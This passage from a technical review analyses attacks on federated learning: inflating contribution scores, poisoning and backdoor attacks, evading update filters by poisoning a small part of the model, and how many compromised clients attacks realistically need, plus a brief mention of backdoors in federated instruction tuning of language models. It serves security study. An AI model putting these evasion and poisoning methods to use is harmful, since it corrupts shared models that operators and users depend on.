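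An attacker with many phones could pool the models they receive. With 500 of the 10,000 phones, it would have about a 97% chance of obtaining any given run of five models. But it would need to control 5% of the phones, and coordinating them would add the traffic that ACE otherwise avoids.

The paper's appendix tests partial selection, but at much higher rates than on phones. The server selected five, seven or all ten clients in each round. Under FedSV with the split by size, the rank gain was 6 with five clients and 8 with seven or ten. Xu and colleagues conclude that ACE is insensitive to client selection. The test covers only FedSV and LOO, because the other three methods require every client in every round. The paper describes a server that broadcasts each new model to the clients. If clients that were not selected in a round still received that round's model, the test did not reproduce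 the main difficulty for a phone.

### Later attacks on contribution scores

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) describe two further attacks in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. They say ACE was tested only on a simple score based on cosine distance, but Xu and colleagues also tested it on FedSV and LOO.

In the Self Improvement attack, the client trains directly on the server's validation set to maximise its score. In tests with five clients and census records, this significantly raised the client's score in almost every case. The attack requires much more than ACE does, because the attacker must have the entire validation set, and Pejo and colleagues assume that it also sees the other clients' updates before sending its own. Memory limits kept them from running the attack on their larger image dataset, so it does poorly on the low-cost goal.

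Self Improvement also makes the global model better at the task the server measures. Pejo and colleagues therefore ask whether it counts as an attack, and argue that the client deserves its higher score under the agreed measure. That argument is weaker if the client learns peculiarities of the validation examples that don't help on new data. The argument doesn't extend to ACE, whose client sends back an estimate of what the others have learned.

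The other attack, Targeted Decrease, lowers a chosen rival's score. It worked with 1% to 3% of the validation set, but the attacker's own score always fell by more than the rival's. Repeating it over many rounds raised the global model's loss so much that ordinary monitoring would reveal the attack. It therefore fails to preserve performance, and it suits only an attacker willing to lower its own score to hurt a competitor.

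*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a different step. To calculate some Shapley values, the server asks clients to retrain models on parts of their data. Suppose a client has two blocks of data. The server values the second block by comparing a model trained on the first block with one trained on both. If the client secretly spoils the first block when training on it alone, the second block appears to add more than it does.

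In tests with three clients and ordinary federated learning, the ACE attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 139% on average. The leave-one-out value rose by more than 50,000%, mainly because it started near zero. The attack does not change the finished model's accuracy, because scoring happens after training. It can still harm the next model if the server uses the scores to choose data. When the server kept only the two data blocks with the highest Shapley values, the attack lowered the next model's accuracy from 89.89% to 83.51%.

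Clients can inflate their scores even more easily when they report the scores themselves. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) studies federated learning without a central server, where malicious clients add a constant to their own scores or to each other's. It measures success by a contribution inflation factor, which is the malicious clients' total contribution with manipulation divided by their total without it. The same ratio for ACE's contribution scores on CIFAR-10 would be about 1.06 under CFFL with an even split and 4.4 under RFFL with the split by size.

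### Protecting the scores

Zheng and colleagues propose Truth-Shapley, which bases a client's total score only on models trained with each participating client's complete data. A client then gains nothing by spoiling part of its data, and their attack had no effect on this score. The guarantee assumes that a client believes its full dataset is the best thing it can contribute. It doesn't cover an ACE client, which has found something better to send than an update from its own data.

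Secure aggregation complicates the problem because it hides individual updates, which all five methods that Xu and colleagues attacked need. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* that under secure aggregation only the client can calculate its own leave-one-out score, so it can report a false one. In their alternative, Everybody-Else, the server calculates each client's score from the other clients' reports.

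A client can't directly change its own score under Everybody-Else, but it can lower other clients' scores. In a test with six clients, one client's report accounted for 13% to 31% of another's score. The method also rewards clients that add nothing. In the paper's example with three clients, a client that doesn't improve any combination still receives a quarter of the total. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that clients train honestly and cheat only when reporting, so they did not test an attack like ACE.

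Their results also cast doubt on scores based on cosine similarity. In tests with nine clients and four image datasets, the ranking of clients by cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.00 to 0.21 with their ranking by approximate Shapley values, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Everybody-Else, the correlation was 0.89 to 0.95. A server that uses cosine similarity may therefore reward the wrong clients even when none of them cheat.

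Pejo and colleagues found that the aggregation rule can distort scores too. They gave five clients labels that ranged from all correct to completely random. Under FedAvg, the client with random labels had an approximate Shapley value of 0.189 and the one with correct labels had 0.203, a difference well within the variation between runs. Their cosine-based scores differed more, at 0.173 and 0.215, but under Krum the client with random labels had the higher cosine-based score. The cosine-based score did better here than in the comparison by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, perhaps because noisy labels change an update's direction more than differences between honest clients' data do.

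A pass/fail threshold is easier to exploit than a graded score. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) compares a system that pays clients by cosine similarity with a more private version that pays all clients above a threshold equally. Late in training, even random noise often passed the threshold and earned as much as honest updates. An ACE update should pass more easily, because it resembles the change in the global model far more closely than noise does.

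Some defences use contribution scores to decide which clients to trust. *Secure-CHG* (2026) calculates Shapley values with a direct formula, without testing every combination of clients. It bases trust on a client's contribution instead of on whether its update looks unusual. This could help against attacks that damage the model, but an attacker that can inflate its score would be given more trust.

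Requiring evidence of training would target ACE's weakness more directly, since its default version never trains. The canaries that Recasens and colleagues use against free-riders might expose it, provided the server changes them often enough that past global models don't already reflect them. *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client show that it did a minimum amount of computation without revealing its data. Creating the proofs adds work for every honest client, especially on phones. The proof would also have to cover the update that the client submits. Otherwise a client could train honestly, prove it, and then send ACE's prediction.

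## How attacks fare under deployment conditions

Most of the attacks described so far were tested in simulation, with an attacker who controlled at least 1% of the clients. On a keyboard app with a billion users, 1% is ten million phones. Two studies examine poisoning under conditions closer to real use. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues reduced the attacker's share to a level they thought an attacker could realistically control. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues gave the clients uneven data, devices and connections, and had the server select clients at random.

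### What a share of the clients costs

Before 2021, researchers who designed untargeted attacks assumed that an attacker could control up to 25% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues applied that figure to Google's Gboard, which has about a billion installations, and calculated that the attacker would need 250 million Android devices. They put the price of a suitable phone at about $25. The attacker would also have to hide from security software and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working whenever the app changed. Someone who controlled millions of phones could make money more directly through fraud. An insider who could control at least 10% of clients could probably control the server too, but most threat models assume the server is honest.

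By one estimate, a model poisoner could control about 0.01% of the clients in a cross-device system. A data poisoner needs less access to each device and might reach 0.1%. Both limits are based on surveys and discussions among specialists, since nobody has measured a real attack of this kind.

A fixed percentage also ignores the size of the system. The table multiplies the $25 price by the number of phones needed.

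| Clients in the system | 0.01% of clients | 1% of clients | 20% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 phone, $25 | 100 phones, $2,500 | 2,000 phones, $50,000 |
| 1 million | 100 phones, $2,500 | 10,000 phones, $250,000 | 200,000 phones, $5 million |
| 1 billion | 100,000 phones, $2.5 million | 10 million phones, $250 million | 200 million phones, $5 billion |

Almost no one could afford the hardware needed to control 20% of a billion-user system. The hardware cost does not rule out controlling 1% of a system with a million clients, and some cross-device systems have only a few thousand. The real cost would be higher than the table shows, because the table leaves out staff and concealment. It could be much lower if the server accepts fake clients, which need no phones, but Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks them.

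### Small shares of attackers, tested in 2021

Shejwalkar and colleagues considered only two kinds of attacker to be realistic. One is a data poisoner who corrupts the training data once, before training starts, and never sees the model. The other is a model poisoner who sees the global model whenever the server picks a client the attacker controls, and adapts each update to that model.

They tested both on three datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, which they divided among 34,000 clients, with 50 taking part in each of 500 rounds. They used 1,000 clients for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for a dataset of customer purchases, with 25 taking part per round in both cases. The table shows the accuracy under plain averaging.

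| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchases | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues interpret this as high robustness because earlier researchers had argued that one malicious client could stop plain averaging from converging. But a ten-point loss is large, and they also argue that a competitor could profit from a loss of three to seven points.

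The figures also differ between sections of the paper. The table uses those from the introduction, but in the results section, FEMNIST accuracy starts at 82.3% and falls by about five points under data poisoning and two under model poisoning. This reverses the introduction's order of which attack does more damage. For CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, and the paper does not explain how the simulation handled that.

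The measure of accuracy is a bigger problem. For each run, Shejwalkar and colleagues took the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round. Under plain averaging, their model poisoner sends an update so large that the model learns nothing more once the server has picked a single malicious client. In the FEMNIST run, the expected number of malicious picks is

$$500 \times 50 \times 0.0001 = 2.5$$

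so the chance of getting through all 500 rounds without one is $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%. The first malicious client would arrive after about 200 rounds on average. The 73.4% is therefore probably a measure of how much the model had learned before it collapsed. An operator would end up with that accuracy only by saving every version, noticing the collapse and going back to the best one.

Random selection protects plain averaging only while rounds are small, because larger rounds would bring the collapse sooner. With the same 0.01% of clients malicious, a server that picks 5,000 clients per round would include at least one malicious client in 39% of rounds, so the first would be picked within two or three rounds on average. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that this attack grows stronger with larger rounds, although round size made no noticeable difference to the other attacks.

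A norm bound removes the advantage of sending an oversized update. If all updates have the same length, 0.01% of clients contribute only 0.01% of the total length. Under norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point at the shares of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. In most settings, the drop stayed below one point even when 1% of clients were malicious.

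Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested whether damage builds up slowly, by running 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy under norm bounding fell by less than five points. They still favour norm bounding because it takes so little computation. It checks each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 clients.

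Limiting the number of training examples per client is a simple protection against data poisoning. In the main tests, a malicious CIFAR-10 client used 50,000 poisoned examples, while an honest one had about 50. A phone could not process that many in a round, so Shejwalkar and colleagues set a realistic ceiling of 100 times the average. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even poisoned datasets 1,000 times the average size did negligible damage when 1% of clients were malicious, whichever aggregation rule the server used. The limit works because a data poisoner does not control the client's software, but a model poisoner does and could ignore it.

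For cross-silo systems, they simulated 50 organisations that train on data from their users, some of whom supply poisoned examples. The poisoned examples had no effect, even under plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning by an organisation, because they consider it impractical to break into a bank or hospital and stay there unnoticed. That argument does not apply to a dishonest member, such as the bank that inflates its score in ACE's example, because a member already controls its own client. In a consortium of ten, that is 10% of the clients.

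All these experiments used untargeted attacks and predate PoisonedFL, XFED and DOPA. Backdoor attacks may need fewer malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 with norm clipping, DOPA, the backdoor attack by Qin and colleagues, usually succeeded with one malicious client in 100. However, this was partly because its trigger also makes unpoisoned models misclassify inputs.

### How often the server picks an attacker

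Many attack papers assume that a fixed number of malicious clients take part in every round. Chen and colleagues show how demanding this is with a system of 100 clients, from which the server picks ten at random. They find that an attacker must control 71 clients to have at least four in a round with 99% probability.

That number matches a binomial approximation, which treats the ten picks as independent. A server does not pick the same client twice in one round, so the exact probability with $K$ malicious clients is

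$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{100-K}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

This gives 98.9% for $K = 68$ and 99.1% for $K = 69$, so 69 clients are enough. The argument still holds after this correction. An attacker with ten of the 100 clients would have four or more selected in only 0.8% of rounds, and none in 33%.

Their second example is weaker. Each client has a 10% chance of selection per round, so Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. This is right for one particular client in five particular rounds. But if an attacker has ten clients and any of them can continue the attack, at least one must be selected in each round. The chance of this is 67% per round and about 13% for all five.

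*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) tests a "persistent" and a "random" version of its attack. In the persistent version, at least one client attacks in every round of the attack period, which assumes that the attacker controls enough clients for one to be picked each time. In the random version, malicious clients attack only when the server happens to pick them.

The share of clients a persistent attack needs depends on how many clients the server picks each round. For a 99% chance of at least one malicious client per round, an attacker needs 36 of 100 clients if the server picks ten. If the server picks 1,000 from a very large population, 0.46% is enough, and if it picks 5,000, about 0.09%. But a single client then has only a thousandth or a five-thousandth of the weight, so it is harder for the attacker to have any influence.

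### Uneven data and devices, tested in 2026

Operators may not use the defences that did well in 2021. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators and listed a robust aggregation rule, such as Krum, for only three. They therefore tested attacks on FedAvg with no defence.

The system had 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random in each round. Between one and ten clients were malicious. The six datasets covered images (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST), text (film reviews and news articles) and tabular data (purchases and hospital records). In the "practical" setting, clients held different mixes of classes, weaker devices made fewer passes over their data, and clients with poor connections were more likely to drop out. In the "ideal" setting, clients did not differ in these ways, except that FEMNIST kept its natural division by writer.

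Chen and colleagues ran six backdoor attacks on image data and four of the six on text and tabular data. They measured each attack's average success over the last tenth of training (BSA) and how much that success varied (BSV).

In the ideal setting, several attacks had almost the highest possible BSA on many datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the data:

| Data | Result in the practical setting |
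|---|---|
| Hospital records | EdgeCase worked at every share of malicious clients; DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse |
| Purchases | DBA reached a high BSA at one share, but main-task accuracy collapsed at the same point; model replacement largely failed |
| CIFAR-10, film reviews, news | Several attacks still had a high BSA |

EdgeCase uses inputs that rarely appear in ordinary data, so honest clients have few examples that contradict the backdoor. This may be why the backdoor survived. DBA splits its trigger into parts and gives each malicious client one part, so the attack is less effective when the server picks only some of those clients.

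Attack success also varied widely from round to round on both image datasets and both tabular datasets, even for attacks with a good average. Adding malicious clients sometimes weakened an attack, and seven did not reliably do better than three.

The length of training may explain part of the difference between datasets. The image models trained for 2,000 rounds and the others for 500, so a single malicious client took part in about 200 rounds on images and 50 on tables. Training length can't explain the whole difference, because several attacks on text remained strong even though the text models also trained for 500 rounds.

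Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated the risk. Their experiments support this for backdoors on an undefended server, but they simulated 100 clients, so the smallest possible share of malicious clients was 1%, 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. Chen and colleagues also implemented untargeted attacks but left out the results because they were incomplete.

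According to the paper's appendix, the ideal and practical settings differ only in how uneven the data, devices and connections are. The drop in success may therefore come mostly from this unevenness. The comparison does not isolate the effect of random selection either, so it does not show how much a fixed schedule of attackers would have inflated the results.

Chen and colleagues also report no running times for the attacks, although they criticise other researchers for ignoring the extra computation that attacks need. In their simulation, a client's device and connection determine how much it trains and how likely it is to drop out. The simulation doesn't count the time the attack itself takes, so A3FL's slow trigger optimisation never makes a client late.

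### Poisoning a small part of the model

A server that filters out unusual updates forces an attacker to choose between a strong update and an inconspicuous one. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could have both. They confined existing attacks to a small part of the model's parameters and made the rest of each update resemble an honest one. They reasoned that some parameters matter much more than others, so changing all of them makes an attack easier to notice without adding much damage.

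They applied the method to four untargeted attacks. The table shows the error rates for two of these attacks on Fashion-MNIST, where 10 of the 50 clients were malicious and all clients held similar data. Sign-flipping reverses the direction of an honest update.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Sign-flipping, whole model | Sign-flipping, small part | Min-Max, whole model | Min-Max, small part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
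| FedAvg | 10.9% | 94.3% | 66.7% | 18.3% | 70.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 10.5% | 10.8% | 76.4% | 43.1% | 66.8% |
| Median | 12.3% | 13.6% | 52.3% | 18.3% | 51.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 10.6% | 11.6% | 31.4% | 21.8% | 31.4% |
| FLTrust | 10.7% | 11.4% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 30.3% |

Under Multi-Krum, sign-flipping went from harmless to highly damaging. Throughout training, the malicious updates were about as far from the other updates as honest ones were, which gave Multi-Krum little basis for rejecting them. The attack became both more effective and better concealed, at least in its updates.

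An operator with even a small validation set would notice the damage to the model, because the error rate was 76% instead of 10%. Guo and colleagues did not test backdoors, so their results don't show whether the same method could hide an attack that keeps the model accurate.

Concealing an attack could weaken it when there was no filter to evade. Under FedAvg, confining sign-flipping to a small part of the model cut the error rate from 94.3% to 66.7%. The other three attacks became stronger even under FedAvg, probably because their original versions are limited in strength to get past filters.

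The method raised the error rate by about 28 points on average across attacks and rules when 20% of clients were malicious, and by about 14 points when 10% were. Guo and colleagues also ran what they call a cross-device test, in which the error rate rose by an average of 27.9 points. But the server in that test picked 40% of the clients in every round, so a malicious client took part in about two rounds out of five, while a phone in a real deployment might take part once or not at all.

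The method also uses a lot of resources. It lets the attacker train a reference model for up to $m$ times as long as an honest client trains, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients. With ten malicious clients, that is up to ten times an honest client's computation, but a phone in the earlier example with a 120-second deadline could do at most 1.67 times. The malicious clients also have to pool their honest updates before they can build the poisoned one, which takes more time and network traffic.

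### The dispute over how many attackers are realistic

Mouri and colleagues write that federated systems are "substantially less secure than previously believed" and disagree that FedAvg alone is enough to protect real ones. They argue that malware could infect a modest fraction of clients, and that with XFED each infected client could then attack without contacting the others. They cite past malware campaigns that spread widely and stayed hidden. Those campaigns make it plausible that many devices could be infected, but they do not show that anyone has controlled 20% of the clients in one federated system.

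The experiments of Mouri and colleagues and Shejwalkar and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions do. Mouri and colleagues usually made 20% of clients malicious and never tested less than 1%. They also left out norm bounding, the defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves found effective attacks against norm bounding once 10% of clients were malicious. Both sets of results can be right, and the disagreement is about how many devices an attacker can control.

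Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) agree that earlier attacks relied on unrealistic assumptions, which they try to avoid in *BadSampler*. Their attack only chooses which examples a malicious client trains on, without changing any example or label. It favours those the model gets most wrong, so that the model does well in training and worse on new data. With at most 10% of clients malicious and 10% of clients taking part per round, they report an accuracy drop of 8.98% under FLTrust, the most effective defence against XFED. A 10% share of malicious clients is still 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning.

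| Work | Attacker's share of clients | The same share of a billion phones |
|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, model poisoning | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, data poisoning | 0.1% | 1 million |
| Qin and colleagues | 1% | 10 million |
| Chen and colleagues | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 million |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 10% | 100 million |
| Dao and colleagues | 10% | 100 million |
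| Guo and colleagues | 10% to 20% | 100 to 200 million |
| Mouri and colleagues | Usually 20% | 200 million |
| Fenaux and colleagues | Up to 40% | 400 million |

Some of these figures were chosen to find the point at which a defence breaks, not to predict how many clients an attacker could control. Fenaux and colleagues, for example, tested up to eight malicious clients out of 20 because that is the most for which Krum's guarantee can hold.

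The last column also means little for a consortium. Qin and colleagues argue that an attacker often controls just one client. A consortium of 100 organisations could plausibly include one dishonest member, but a single phone among a billion would almost never take part in training.

Backdoors complicate the argument that a small number of malicious clients can do little harm. *CARVY-FL* (2026), a paper on defences, warns that even a few malicious clients can cause many wrong answers while the model keeps its normal accuracy. In the word-prediction experiment in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, a backdoor planted by 0.01% of the clients worked half the time, but the attack relied on scaling up their updates, which a norm bound limits.

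An attacker may not need to control any clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studies clients that jointly train a language model to follow instructions. It argues that a practical threat may come from small amounts of untrusted data spread across honest clients, rather than from a few malicious ones. An honest client that trains on text from elsewhere could unknowingly pass on a backdoor. The cost of taking over phones would then not indicate how many clients send poisoned updates.

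### Which goal fails first

| Condition | First goal to fail | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Very few malicious phones, norm bound | Effectiveness | Untargeted attacks cost about one point of accuracy or less |
| Very few malicious phones, plain averaging | Preserved accuracy | One oversized update stops the model from learning |
| Random selection | Effectiveness | Attacks that need several malicious clients at once rarely get them |
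| Uneven data and devices | Effectiveness or preserved accuracy | Most of the attacks tested weaken on hospital records; DBA ruins accuracy on purchases |
| Filters that compare updates | Effectiveness | Poisoning a small part of the model restores it, but takes more computation |
| A fixed deadline for each round | Low cost | Clients that do too much extra work miss the round |
| Only selected clients receive the model | Effectiveness | XFED and ACE lack the earlier models they need |

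When an attack fails to meet one design goal, the attacker can often fix this by giving up another. If random selection leaves too few malicious clients in a round, the attacker can scale up the updates of those the server does pick, though this may reduce the model's accuracy. If a malicious client lacks earlier global models, it can download every version, which greatly increases its network traffic.

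Several of these conditions don't apply in a consortium, where every member takes part in every round, receives every model and has computing power to spare. A bank that wants to inflate its score also doesn't need to control another member's client. ACE's main tests, in which all ten clients take part, therefore resemble a real consortium more closely than most backdoor tests resemble a real phone network. Consortium members still have uneven data, but this often helped ACE.
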